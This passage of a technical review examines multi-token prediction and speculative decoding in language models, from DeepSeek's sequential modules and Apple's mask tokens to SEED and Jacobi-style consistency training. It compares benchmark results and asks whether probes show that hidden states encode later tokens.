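In a section they label as speculation, Gloeckle and colleagues suggest another reason why the loss might help. Let X be the next token and Y the one after it, both given the text so far. H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is what remains of it once Y is known. I(X; Y) is the mutual information between them. Next-token training at this position tries to predict X, and two-token training tries to predict both:

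H(X) = H(X | Y) + I(X; Y)

H(X) + H(Y) = H(X | Y) + 2 I(X; Y) + H(Y | X)

They drop H(Y | X) because the same uncertainty appears again at the next position. The remaining terms match those for next-token prediction, except that I(X; Y) counts twice. Two-token training therefore puts more weight on the aspects of the next token that are connected to what follows.

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun, so this extra weight should make it more useful for the model to work out "accountant" before writing "an".

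But the argument concerns the uncertainty in the text, not how a network reduces it. A model could do so by storing the noun in the state before the article, or by getting better at predicting articles in some other way. The H(Y | X) term also remains. At the earlier position the model has to predict Y without having read X, and some of the effort this takes may be wasted on details that can't be predicted without X. That could be one reason predicting four tokens hurt the smallest models.

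### DeepSeek's sequential modules

The Chinese company DeepSeek changed the design for its model DeepSeek-V3. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, extra modules predict the later tokens one after another, and each also receives the correct token in between. For the module at depth k, the calculation at position i is

hᵢᵏ = TRMₖ( Mₖ [ norm(hᵢᵏ⁻¹) ; norm(Emb(tᵢ₊ₖ)) ] )

At depth 1, hᵢ⁰ is the main model's hidden state, for example at the word "in", and Emb(tᵢ₊₁) is the embedding of the next word, "New". The module joins the two vectors, and a matrix M reduces the result to the size of a hidden state. One transformer block, TRM, then processes it, and the main model's output layer turns it into a prediction of "York". DeepSeek averages the losses of all the modules, multiplies the average by a weight λ and adds the result to the ordinary loss.

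Because the module receives "New", the hidden state at "in" only has to supply what "New" leaves open, much as in Pal and colleagues' transplants. Training therefore puts less pressure on that state to identify "York" than it does with parallel heads. The technical report mentions only as a possibility that the objective lets the model "pre-plan its representations".

DeepSeek can discard the multi-token prediction modules after training or use them to draft tokens for the main model to check. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the main model accepts 80 to 90 percent of the drafts for the token after next, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast. This is weak evidence that the main model plans ahead, because the module has its own transformer block and the token after next is often easy to predict once the next token is known.

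Several other developers have adopted multi-token training. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) lists MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next as models that use DeepSeek's design. Huang and colleagues also name Nvidia's Nemotron 3 as a model trained to predict several tokens, and Zuhri and colleagues name Ling-V2. Developers could have adopted the method just for faster generation, so its popularity doesn't show that it improves planning. They can also add multi-token prediction to a finished model, but when Gloeckle and colleagues tried this with Llama 2, its scores hardly improved.

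### Predicting a summary or an order

Exact tokens far ahead are hard to predict, and many of them don't matter. Mahajan and colleagues therefore trained a single extra head to predict a summary of the coming text. The simpler of their two summaries lists the tokens that will appear within a certain window, regardless of order. On star graphs with two paths of length 6 and 8, where multi-token prediction had failed, this raised accuracy to 100 percent.

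Such a list treats irrelevant tokens the same as relevant ones, so they also trained a second language model that reads text from right to left. After it has read from the end of the text back to the token after next, its hidden state contains what the later text reveals about the next token. The extra head of the main model learns to predict this state from the text so far.

They trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens, with one extra head for each method. The table gives the percentage of science questions from ARC answered correctly, and the percentage of problems in the mathematics and programming benchmarks solved within 16 attempts.

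| Benchmark | Next token only | One extra token | DeepSeek's design | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 73.6 | 61.7 | 76.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.1 | 55.2 | 42.6 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 70.5 |
| MATH | 34.2 | 30.9 | 33.5 | 35.1 |
| MBPP | 65.7 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 47.8 | 54.1 | 52.6 | 54.1 |

The learned summary did best or tied for best on every benchmark except GSM8K, where plain next-token training did best. Some of the differences are small, and the learned summary's lead over next-token training on MATH is well within the margin of error. The method also roughly doubles the training compute, because the right-to-left model is as large as the main one. At 3 billion parameters, DeepSeek's design did better on most benchmarks.

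Predicting tokens further ahead doesn't help by itself. When Mahajan and colleagues trained the extra head to predict a token picked at random from the next 32, the model scored 59.8 percent on GSM8K, compared with 67.8 percent when the head was trained to predict the token after next.

Zuhri and colleagues instead train the model to predict the order in which tokens will appear. If a token next occurs d places ahead, within a window of W tokens, it gets the score W − d. Tokens that don't occur in the window get no score. A softmax turns the scores into target weights, and an extra output matrix learns to reproduce those weights from the final hidden state.

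These targets mostly reflect the next few tokens, even though the window was as long as the training texts. The weight falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) with each further position. In a text without repeated words, the next token therefore gets 63 percent of the weight, the second 23 percent, the third 9 percent, and all tokens from the fifth onwards less than 2 percent combined. This may be why changing the window from 4 to 4,096 tokens had no consistent effect on benchmark scores.

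The method nevertheless reached 100 percent on all four kinds of star graph that Zuhri and colleagues tried, including the one where four heads had failed. When used to pretrain a model with 7 billion parameters, it beat next-token training on seven of nine standard benchmarks, while parallel multi-token prediction lost to next-token training on seven. After further training on mathematics, it led on GSM8K with 55.6 percent, against 53.5 for next-token training, but was slightly behind on MATH. Zuhri and colleagues' version of DeepSeek's design scored only 7.5 percent on GSM8K. They suspect overfitting, so this result probably doesn't reflect how well DeepSeek's own models work.

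### What researchers measured inside the models

Better benchmark scores don't show that a model's hidden states contain more information about later tokens. Zuhri and colleagues used each 7-billion-parameter model's extra heads to draft upcoming tokens and counted how many the model accepted per check. The average was about 3 for DeepSeek's design, 2.1 to 2.5 for parallel heads, and only about 1.5 for token-order prediction, which had the best benchmark scores overall. The count is somewhat unfair to token-order prediction, because its ranking can list each token only once and so can't draft a phrase that repeats a word. Still, models that draft well are not necessarily better at other tasks.

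Drafting is also a poor measure of what one hidden state contains, because a head with its own transformer layer can attend to all earlier positions and compute the later tokens itself. Gloeckle and colleagues also tried linear heads, which they compare to linear probing. These heads can succeed only if the trunk makes the later tokens linearly readable from a single state. The model with linear heads solved 33.6 percent of MBPP problems, compared with 33.8 percent with transformer heads and 30.0 percent with next-token training. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to depend on computation in the heads, but the comparison covers only programming scores, not the heads' prediction accuracy.

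Gloeckle and colleagues also remark that next-token models can predict later tokens to some extent, as Pal and colleagues found, but less well than models trained to do so. This is probably true, but the two studies used different models, data and readouts. Pal and colleagues trained their readouts on a finished model, while Gloeckle and colleagues trained the heads and the trunk together, so some of the difference in accuracy could come from the heads rather than the trunk.

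Huang and colleagues trained two standard eight-layer transformers on star graphs with five paths, then averaged each model's attention weights at the step where it had to choose the first node. The next-token model attended mainly to the start node, in layers 7 and 8. The three-token model attended mainly to the goal, in layers 3 and 4, as one would expect if it worked backwards.

This supports their account of the circuit, but attention weights show only which positions a model takes information from, not what that information is or whether the answer depends on it. The two models also differed in accuracy as well as training. The three-token model solved every test puzzle, while the next-token model solved 20 percent, which is chance. Any model that solves the puzzle has to take the goal into account, whatever its training objective. The binary tree would allow a fairer comparison, because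 next-token models can learn that task too. If two models solved it equally well and only the multi-token one worked back from the goal, the objective would be the likely cause.

In experiments with small models, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues came closer to comparing hidden states directly, and found no consistent difference between the two kinds of training.

A more decisive test would use two language models trained on the same data, one with extra heads and one without. After removing the extra heads, researchers could train identical probes on both models and measure how far each probe beats a bigram baseline. They could then use patching, holding the words in between fixed, to test whether the models use the information the probes find. Hanna and Ameisen's task of choosing between "a" and "an" would be a natural test of backward planning. If the mutual-information argument is right, multi-token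 training should enable smaller models to pass it.

Even this comparison would need to account for which layer each state comes from. In Gloeckle and colleagues' equal-parameter design, a four-token model has three fewer layers in its trunk, and its next-token head adds one layer on top. The last state that all the heads share is therefore one layer away from the next-token prediction. Probes recover later tokens best from the middle layers of ordinary models, so comparing this state with an ordinary model's final one could make multi-token training look more effective than it is.

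## Fine-tuning a model to draft its own next tokens

Developers can also teach a trained model to predict several tokens at once, usually to speed up text generation. Some methods keep the model's weights fixed and only add a way to read out predictions it can already make. Others retrain the weights, so the hidden states themselves may come to contain more information about later tokens. The 2026 method SEED retrains the weights, and its developers suggest this makes the model plan ahead. Their probes found more information about later tokens, but only at one layer of a small model, and they didn't test whether the model uses this information to choose its words.

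*On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) groups such methods by whether the multi-token training happens during or after pretraining. For hidden states, it matters more whether the training changes how the model processes ordinary tokens, which training after pretraining may or may not do.

### One round of drafting and checking

Most of these methods rely on speculative decoding, in which a fast procedure drafts several tokens and the full model then checks them all at once. During text generation, hardware spends most of its time loading the model's weights from memory, so running the model on five tokens takes little longer than running it on one.

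Suppose that the text so far is "Madison Square Garden is located in" and the drafter proposes "New York City and". The round then goes like this:

1. The model runs once on the text with the four drafted tokens attached. At each position from "in" onwards, it produces its own choice of next token.
2. It chooses "New" after "in", "York" after "New" and "City" after "York", so the first three drafted tokens are correct.
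3. After "City" it chooses a full stop, so the software discards "and", along with the model's prediction of what follows "and".
4. The software keeps "New York City" and adds the full stop, which the model has already computed.

The round yields four tokens for one pass through the full model. A perfect draft would have yielded five, and a draft with a wrong first token would have yielded only one. If the model always picks its most likely token and the software accepts only exact matches, the text is the same as it would be without drafting.

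The gain depends on the number of drafted tokens d, the share r of them that the model accepts, and the cost c of drafting one token, as a fraction of a full pass:

speedup ≈ (d·r + 1) / (d·c + 1)

Because drafters do computation of their own, r is only a rough guide to what the hidden states contain.

### Mask tokens on an unchanged model

In *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025), Samragh, Kundu and colleagues at Apple began with an informal test, giving a pretrained model the question "what is two plus two?" followed by a row of meaningless placeholder tokens. At the placeholders, the correct tokens of the answer "two plus two equals four" were among the model's 200 highest-ranked predictions, although nobody had trained it to predict tokens across a gap.

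To sharpen these predictions, they append up to eight special mask tokens to the text and train the model to predict one later token at each. If the text ends in "in", the model predicts "New" there as usual, "York" at the first mask and "City" at the second. The training uses low-rank adapters (LoRA), which add the product of two thin matrices, A and B, to each frozen weight matrix W. In the Apple version, a gate I(t) switches the adapters on only at masks:

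y = W·x + I(t)·A·B·x

The gate is zero at ordinary tokens, and these tokens can't attend to masks, so the model computes their hidden states exactly as before. The training therefore can't add any information to them.

If the model guessed the token at each mask independently, it might combine "New York" and "Los Angeles" into "New Angeles". A small extra network therefore chooses each drafted token using both the mask's final state and the previous drafted token. Another part of the training loss pulls the mask's final state towards the state the model would have at that position if the real words were there.

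Samragh and colleagues trained these additions on Tulu3-8B, a chat model based on Llama 3. The table shows how many tokens the model produced per pass.

| Task | 1 mask | 4 masks | 8 masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval) | 1.86 | 3.87 | 5.35 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.84 | 3.75 | 5.22 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval) | 1.61 | 2.31 | 2.52 |
| Factual questions (PopQA) | 1.48 | 1.85 | 1.91 |
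| Average of all 13 benchmarks | 1.67 | 2.69 | 3.17 |

With one mask, the model drafted the token after next correctly about two thirds of the time on average. Extra masks helped much more with code and mathematics, where text is more predictable, than with factual answers.

Samragh and colleagues call these figures speedups, but they measure the number of passes, not time. When SEED's developers reimplemented the method on two smaller models, it made generation only 1.4 and 1.6 times as fast. One reason is that the drafting network must score the whole vocabulary again for each drafted token. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, doing this four times is equivalent to 0.72 of a full pass.

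Without the gate, the adapters also changed the states of ordinary tokens. The total training loss fell just as much, but next-token loss rose and accuracy on science questions dropped sharply. So training that changes the ordinary states can improve predictions of later tokens while worsening predictions of the next one.

### Drafting with no training at all

Goel, Gagrani and colleagues (2026) use no adapters in *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing*. They insert a made-up token whose embedding starts as the average of the prompt's token embeddings and shifts slightly towards each new token as the model writes. Despite the title, they train no probe, and they keep all weights frozen, so ordinary tokens again have the same hidden states as before. The software accepts only drafts that match the model's own choice.

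On four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, the method produced 1.63 to 1.74 tokens per pass at the larger of two main computing budgets. Generation was 1.22 to 1.48 times as fast as normal. Apple's gains were larger, even though this method let the model check many candidates for each position. With one mask and the smaller budget, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model checked 14 candidates for the token after next, and the right one was among them 63 percent of the time. Apple's trained version was right slightly more often with a single guess, though on different tasks. Evidently the untrained model can roughly predict the later token, and training can make that prediction much more precise.

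The content of the inserted token hardly matters. With two masks in the same Llama model, the average embedding gave 1.71 tokens per pass, and a random vector with the same overall mean and spread as the vocabulary embeddings gave 1.69. The model therefore relies almost entirely on the surrounding text and the position of the gap.

Both methods show that a next-token model can predict later tokens with little or no training, but they don't show that the state at "in" already contained "York". A probe reads one finished state, whereas a mask position runs through every layer and can attend to the whole prefix. It could work out "York" from "Madison Square Garden" and the missing word. Samragh and colleagues found that adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible, still gave a reasonable number of tokens per pass. They conclude that the pretrained model already has substantial knowledge of future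 tokens. This seems right if it refers to what the weights can compute, but results from mask positions don't show whether an earlier state had already stored that information.

Goel and colleagues also compared the state at a mask with the state at the real next token, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the similarity rose after layer 15 to about 0.45 for accepted drafts and 0.35 for rejected ones. One possible explanation is that the upper layers at the mask read the nearly finished prediction of "New" from the state at "in", then continue as if "New" were there. In that case, the state at "in" would only need to contain information about the next token, as ordinary training already requires.

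### SEED: drafting with the last two layers

*SEED* (Lin, Pynadath and Zhang, 2026) retrains a model so that its last few layers can draft tokens on their own. It splits a 28-layer model into 26 layers that process the text and two that turn the result into predictions. Ordinary generation runs each new token through all 28 layers, but SEED's drafter feeds the latest token's raw embedding straight into layer 27.

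This is possible because layers 27 and 28 have already stored keys and values for earlier tokens. A layer can read only what the same layer stored, so these two can read the most thoroughly processed version of the text. Suppose the model has checked everything up to "in" and chosen "New". The drafter embeds "New", attends to the stored keys and values at "in" and earlier positions, and proposes "York". It then embeds "York" and proposes "City", and so on, until the full model checks the draft and stores thoroughly processed keys and values for the accepted tokens.

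To train the drafter, Lin and colleagues add a second loss to the usual one:

L = (L_next + λ·L_draft) / (1 + λ)

L_next is the ordinary next-token loss, computed with all 28 layers. L_draft is computed on training text cut into blocks of ten tokens. The last two layers must predict each token from the raw embeddings of the preceding tokens in the block and the deep activations of all earlier blocks. The weight λ is normally 1.

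The drafting loss strengthens the incentive for pre-caching. In ordinary training, the model has all 28 layers at "New" to work out "York", so little of that work has to be done at "in". SEED's drafter has only two layers at "New", so anything they can't compute must already be in the activations stored at earlier positions. Part of the improvement may still come from the two drafting layers learning to make better use of what earlier positions already stored.

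Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each of four tasks, starting from Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The table compares each with a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for news summaries, which are scored by word overlap with a reference summary (ROUGE-1).

| Task | 1.7B, ordinary | 1.7B, SEED | Speedup | 4B, ordinary | 4B, SEED | Speedup |
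|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.3 | 57.1 | 2.4 | 75.1 | 76.0 | 2.6 |
| Programming (KodCode) | 66.5 | 68.8 | 2.9 | 76.2 | 81.0 | 2.9 |
| Science questions (ScienceQA) | 93.2 | 95.5 | 3.1 | 95.4 | 96.8 | 3.4 |
| News summaries | 38.6 | 39.2 | 1.8 | 39.0 | 39.8 | 1.8 |

On average, SEED made the smaller model 2.6 times as fast and the larger one 2.7 times. These figures are for a drafter that stops when its confidence is low and proposes several alternatives where more than one token is plausible. With fixed drafts of four tokens and no alternatives, the 1.7B model accepted 73 percent of the drafted tokens on GSM8K. One drafting step takes 0.239 times as long as a full pass, so the formula above gives a speedup of 2.0, which is about what Lin and colleagues measured.

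The stored activations clearly help the drafter. LayerSkip, an older method, drafts with the model's first eight layers, which can attend only to shallow activations. Its acceptance rate in the same test was 43 percent, even though it uses four times as many layers as SEED. Apple's method, which leaves the states of ordinary tokens unchanged, reached 70 percent. An ordinary model could therefore predict most of what SEED's drafter predicts if it ran all its layers at the masks. SEED may mainly make the model do more of this computation earlier, when it processes the preceding text.

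### Do better drafts explain the higher scores?

Lin and colleagues attribute the gains in accuracy to planning ahead. They argue that drafting well requires the first 26 layers to encode information about later tokens in their hidden states, and that this information then helps the full model solve the task.

The gains are uncertain. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so chance could easily produce differences as small as those in the table. When only the number of drafting layers changed, the 1.7B model's accuracy varied between 57.0 and 59.4 percent, with no clear trend. The improvements on KodCode for the 4B model and on ScienceQA for the 1.7B model are more convincing.

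If better preparation for later tokens caused the gains, a model that drafts better should also tend to solve more problems. Lin and colleagues varied the weight of the drafting loss on GSM8K, where ordinary fine-tuning scored 56.3 percent:

| Weight λ | Accuracy (%) | Drafted tokens accepted per check | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.5 | 3.0 | 81.5 |
| 0.5 | 59.1 | 3.7 | 87.6 |
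| 1.0 | 57.1 | 4.0 | 91.8 |
| 1.5 | 55.5 | 4.0 | 92.1 |
| 2.0 | 55.1 | 4.0 | 91.4 |

Raising the weight of the drafting loss from 0.5 to 2.0 made the accepted drafts slightly longer but lowered accuracy from 59.1 to 55.1 percent, below that of ordinary fine-tuning. The lowest weight produced the worst drafts but nearly the best accuracy. These results would also fit a simpler explanation, that a small additional loss keeps the model from overfitting a small training set.

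Two other experiments support the same conclusion. In one, Lin and colleagues took a model already fine-tuned on GSM8K and gave it a second round of training with SEED. It drafted almost as well as the model trained with SEED from the start, but its accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. In the other, they gave the drafter its own copy of the last two layers instead of sharing them with the full model. The drafter still used the full model's stored activations. The acceptance rate fell only from 73.0 to 68.5 percent, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 57.5 to 44.1 percent.

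They take this as evidence that sharing layers keeps the drafter and the full model aligned. The result also fits poorly with the planning explanation. Since the two no longer shared any weights, the drafting loss could affect the full model only through the activations the full model stored for the drafter. Under the planning explanation, this pressure should teach the model to plan, but here it apparently did serious harm. The comparison covers only one task and one small model, so it is weak evidence.

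### What the probes found near layer 26

Linear probes provide more direct evidence. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two 1.7B models on GSM8K, one using SEED with blocks of four tokens and the other in the ordinary way. They collected the states after layer 26 at 20,000 positions in the answers and trained five probes on each model to predict the tokens one to five places ahead. In two runs with different random seeds, the probes predicted distant tokens better from the SEED model's states. They also present probes on KodCode and ScienceQA as support.

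They also compared the two models' states layer by layer with centred kernel alignment, which measures whether inputs that have similar states in one network also have similar states in the other. The early and middle layers remained very similar. The largest differences were near layer 26, where the processing layers end and the drafting layers begin.

Pal and colleagues recovered later tokens best from the middle layers of an ordinary model, so layer 26 is a poor place to look for them in such a model. SEED training encourages the model to keep this information at layer 26, because layer 27 computes its keys and values from layer 26's output. The training may therefore have moved information up from lower layers rather than added any. Running the same probes on every layer would show which happened.

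The models may also have processed the question differently. In SEED's training, tokens in the prompt attend to each other in both directions, unlike in a standard language model. Lin and colleagues don't say whether the ordinary model in the probe comparison also had two-way attention. If it didn't, some of the difference in probe results could come from SEED's better representation of the question, which the hidden states in the answer would draw on.

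*LightMTP* (2026) provides a larger comparison, though for models that had multi-token training from the start. It uses linear probes trained on the last hidden states, with up to 2 million positions for each distance from 1 to 20 tokens and the same positions for every model. All the multi-token models were better than the next-token model at anticipating later tokens, but many were worse at predicting the next one. A version of Gloeckle and colleagues' parallel-head design had the largest advantage from 2 to 5 tokens ahead. Its advantage then shrank, and from 12 tokens onwards it did worse than the next-token model.

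The loss of accuracy on the next token makes the gain more convincing. If the probes were only reading the next token and predicting its usual successor, they should do worse on models that predict the next token less well. But these probes also read only one layer, the last, so they don't show whether the multi-token models contain more information overall.

None of these probes shows whether the full model uses the extra information. In SEED, the drafter uses the stored activations, but the full model determines every final token and could compute each one from scratch. Patching the stored activations would test this, but Lin and colleagues didn't try it. All their models were also small and fine-tuned for a single task.

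### Making the text easier to predict

Retraining can also raise acceptance rates without adding information to the hidden states, because a model that writes more predictable text is easier to draft for. For example, in *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction*, researchers at Tencent trained drafting heads to imitate the predictions of a model's main head, and normally prevented the imitation loss from adjusting the main head's scores. Without this restriction, training could also make the main head more like the drafting heads. With one drafting head, removing the restriction raised average acceptance from 90.1 to 94.3 percent, but lowered the main head's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 11.7 to 10.2 percent.

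In *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation*, Kirchenbauer, Hans and colleagues (2026) retrain all of a model's weights so that it can write up to 16 tokens at once, with no check afterwards. During training, a frozen copy of the original model selects the token it would have chosen at each position in a block, given the retrained model's own preceding tokens. This penalises combinations like "New Angeles", whose words are plausible individually but not together. Training towards a single choice at each position also deliberately makes the model more certain, because blocks tend to be more coherent when the model is confident.

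When generating, the model keeps only the tokens at the start of a block to which it gives at least 90 percent probability. On GSM8K, this produced more than three tokens per pass, and accuracy fell by less than 3 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and about 7 percent for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. No full model checks the draft, so errors in it stay in the text.

Neither study measured hidden states, so their results can't show whether the models got better at anticipating future tokens or their writing became more predictable. This is less of a problem for SEED's probes, because Lin and colleagues scored them on the dataset's own solutions, which don't depend on what the model would have written.

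## Consistency training: finishing a block of tokens in fewer steps

A model can also draft for itself with Jacobi decoding, in which it guesses a whole block of tokens and revises it until nothing changes. This barely speeds up an ordinary model. Consistency training teaches the model to finish the block in fewer passes, so it has to predict later tokens while earlier ones are still wrong. The training should put more information about later tokens into the hidden states, but there seem to be no published measurements of this.

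### Four tokens in four passes

Suppose that the text so far is "Madison Square Garden is located in" and the block has four positions. The software fills them with arbitrary tokens, such as random words from the prompt, and runs the model once over the text and the block together. At every position, the model picks its most likely token given the text and the current guesses at earlier positions:

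yᵢ⁽ʲ⁺¹⁾ = most likely token after x, y₁⁽ʲ⁾ … yᵢ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾

Here x is the text so far, and yᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the token at position i after j passes. A run might look like this (the wrong guesses are invented):

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | Square | is | Garden | in |
| After pass 1 | New | Garden | a | and |
| After pass 2 | New | York | , | small |
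| After pass 3 | New | York | City | and |
| After pass 4 | New | York | City | . |

The first position depends only on the text before the block, so it is correct after one pass. The second is then correct after two passes, and so on. As *XPress* (2026) explains, a block of B tokens therefore settles in at most B passes, and the result always matches what the model would have written by choosing the most likely token, one token at a time.

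Four passes for four tokens is no improvement over generating them one at a time. To save a pass, the model has to predict a later token correctly while an earlier one is still wrong. If it had produced "York" in pass 1, it would have had "New York" as input in pass 2 and produced "City". But in pass 1 the first position held "Square", so the model would have had to predict "York" after "located in Square".

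Ordinary models rarely manage this. In tests reported in *CLLMs* (Kou, Hu and colleagues, 2024), they settled only 1.1 tokens per pass. *Make Some Noise* (2024) attributes such results to a lack of denoising ability, which is the ability to recover the right tokens from corrupted text. This is unsurprising, since teacher forcing trains models only on uncorrupted text.

### Training on the model's own wrong guesses

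Kou and colleagues first run Jacobi decoding on many prompts and save every intermediate guess along with the finished block. They then train the model to go from any of these guesses straight to the finished block. For a guess y and a finished block y*, the consistency loss is

L_cons = Σᵢ KL( q(· | x, y*₁ … y*ᵢ₋₁) ; q_θ(· | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) )

The first distribution is the model's own prediction when the earlier tokens in the block are right, and training treats it as a fixed target. The second is its prediction from the guess. After pass 1 in the example, the model reads "New Garden" at the third position and has to predict "City", as it would after "New York".

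Consistency training is named after consistency models for images, which turn a noisy picture at any stage into the finished one in one step. Kou and colleagues include the intermediate guesses in training because going straight from random tokens to a long finished block was too hard to learn. They also correct some randomly chosen wrong tokens to add variety, since the saved guesses usually consist of right tokens followed by wrong ones.

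To preserve quality, they add the ordinary next-token loss on the original model's complete responses:

L = L_cons + w·L_next

The weight w has a large effect on accuracy. On GSM8K, a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way solved 59.1 percent of the problems. With w = 1, the consistency model was 3.2 times as fast but solved only 51.3 percent. With w = 10, it was 3.0 times as fast and solved 56.4 percent.

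The table compares models with 7 billion parameters after ordinary fine-tuning and after consistency training. Scores are percentages, except for chat, where they are ratings out of 10. Blocks had 16 tokens in the first two rows and 32 in the others.

| Task | Score | Speedup | Tokens settled per pass | Tokens right early, per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 59.1 → 56.4 | 3.0 | 1.1 → 2.8 | 0.1 → 2.0 |
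| Database queries (Spider) | 70.0 → 69.3 | 3.4 | 1.1 → 5.7 | 0.4 → 1.6 |
| Python (CodeSearchNet) | 60.4 → 59.2 | 2.5 | 1.1 → 4.0 | 0.4 → 6.8 |
| Chat (MT-bench) | 6.5 → 6.4 | 2.4 | 1.1 → 2.2 | 0.3 → 4.8 |

The lower scores come from the retraining rather than the parallel decoding, since the retrained models score the same when they write one token at a time. After retraining, perplexity on ordinary text (lower means better predictions) rose from 8.0 to 9.5 for the WikiText2 collection but fell from 15.6 to 15.3 for the PTB collection.

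Because the method doesn't mark guessed tokens as guesses, a model that learns to discount odd words in a block may also give odd words in real text too little weight. The WikiText2 result is consistent with this, but the PTB result isn't.

### Tokens that are right before their neighbours

The last column of the table counts what Kou and colleagues call stationary tokens, which are already right while an earlier token in the block is still wrong, and which stay right in later passes. Ordinary models also occasionally get a token right this early. In one database query, the original model wrote "country" and the first letter of "HAVING" early, but then overwrote them with wrong tokens.

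Kou and colleagues attribute the improvement to collocations, words that often occur together, such as "talk to" or "SELECT … FROM" in database queries. This explanation fits the number of tokens settled per pass, which is highest for database queries and lowest for chat. It fits the number of stationary tokens less well, since chat has more of them per block than database queries, even after adjusting for block length. However, database queries settle in so few passes that their tokens have little opportunity to become correct early.

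A stationary token shows that the model can sometimes predict a later token even when the tokens just before it are wrong. Some of these tokens may be easy to guess from the format alone. Kou and colleagues mention spaces, line breaks and special characters among the patterns the models learn.

### Jacobi Forcing

A modern graphics processor can handle 64 tokens in parallel about as quickly as one, so larger blocks could speed up generation if the model settled more tokens per pass. Models trained with the original method settle roughly the same number however large the block is, because tokens are hard to predict after a long run of wrong ones. *Fast and Accurate Causal Parallel Decoding using Jacobi Forcing* (Hu, Kou and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with more gradual training.

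The training method splits each response into blocks of 16 tokens and uses one saved guess for each block. The share of wrong tokens in the guesses rises from zero in the first block to nearly 100% in the sixteenth, then starts again from zero. At each block, the model receives the guesses for earlier blocks instead of the finished text, and is trained to match the predictions it would make from the finished text. It therefore trains on errors throughout the context, but not on very long runs of them. In a small-scale test, the model needed 0.46 passes per token with this order, compared with 0.51 with a random order and 0.62 when the share of wrong tokens fell instead of rising.

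After 10,000 training steps, Hu and colleagues save new guesses from the retrained model, in blocks of 32 tokens, and train for another 10,000 steps. This second round makes generation about 20 percent faster. They compared the result with their own version of the earlier method, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Earlier method, accuracy (%) | Speedup | Jacobi Forcing, accuracy (%) | Speedup |
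|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 87.8 | 87.8 | 2.50 | 83.5 | 3.86 |
| MBPP | 74.3 | 71.4 | 1.94 | 70.4 | 2.57 |
| GSM8K | 92.4 | 92.2 | 2.08 | 91.4 | 3.50 |
| MATH | 77.0 | 77.2 | 2.04 | 77.4 | 3.65 |

Jacobi Forcing was much faster on all four benchmarks. It was somewhat less accurate on the programming tasks, though the drop on HumanEval was only seven of 164 problems. Without retraining, Jacobi decoding settled 1.03 tokens per pass on HumanEval and was slightly slower than writing one token at a time.

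Hao AI Lab's *Jacobi Forcing*, a blog post by the group behind both methods, reports that the guesses also changed and now contain long runs of tokens that match the final text but are sometimes in the wrong position. In the running example, "York City" might appear one place too late. The decoder can save such runs and try them again where they fit, and it can start a second block before finishing the first. Together, these additions raised the speedup on HumanEval only from 3.86 to 3.97.

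The misplaced runs suggest that a model can predict a phrase before it can predict the phrase's exact position. If hidden states also encode upcoming phrases without their exact positions, a probe trained to predict the token exactly k places ahead would underestimate how much information those states contain about future tokens.

### Related methods from 2026

Both methods assume that the model always picks its most likely token, but in practice models often sample at random. *K-Forcing* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write several sampled tokens in one pass by giving it the random numbers in advance. Suppose "New" has a probability of 0.6 and "Los" has a probability of 0.4. A random number below 0.6 selects "New", and a higher one selects "Los". This number is also an input at the second position, so the model can work out which word was selected and continue with "York"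 or "Angeles". With four tokens per pass, generation was about 2.4 to 3.5 times as fast, with a modest loss of quality.

*CForce* (2026) applies consistency training to diffusion language models, which start from masked text and reveal tokens over several rounds. It trains the model so that its predictions in early rounds, when most of the text is still hidden, match those from later rounds.

In other recent work, a drafter proposes tokens and the main model makes the final check. *JetSpec*, whose code comes from Hao AI Lab, drafts a branching tree of candidate tokens in parallel and speeds up generation by up to 9.64× on a set of mathematics problems. *JetSpec++* (2026) trains its drafter partly on unfinished Jacobi blocks. Since this training is applied to the drafter, it gives no reason to expect a change in the main model's hidden states.

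### What the objective asks of hidden states

When the model has to predict "City", consistency training often replaces "New York" with wrong tokens. The model then has to get the information elsewhere, most reliably from the text before the block, which is already final.

The training therefore strengthens the incentive for pre-caching at "in", whereas Apple's gated adapters left that state unchanged.

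Training a model to settle several tokens per pass may also lead it to choose the next token in lower layers, because information can only move up through the layers within a single pass. If "York" depends on the choice of "New", the model has to choose "New" well below the top layer at "in", so that enough layers remain at the next position to use that choice.

However, the model could meet the objective without storing anything more at "in". It could work out each token at that token's own position, as with Apple's mask tokens, and learn to ignore neighbouring guesses that look wrong. The guesses may also help it, because after the first pass they are the model's own predictions from the text. Even wrong guesses can be useful, for example when they contain the right phrase in the wrong place.

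In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, a model trained with guesses for earlier blocks in its context was 3.6 times as fast as ordinary generation, while one trained with a cleaner context was only 1.9 times as fast, at the same accuracy. This doesn't show whether the first model stores more about later tokens in the text's hidden states or is just better at ignoring or repairing bad guesses. Its training also resembled the conditions of Jacobi decoding more closely, which should help in either case.

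No published study appears to have used probes or patching to compare a model before and after consistency training, so the claim that this training makes hidden states encode more about later tokens is only an inference from the training objective. The closest comparison is the probing in SEED, where Lin and colleagues used a different loss and examined only one layer.

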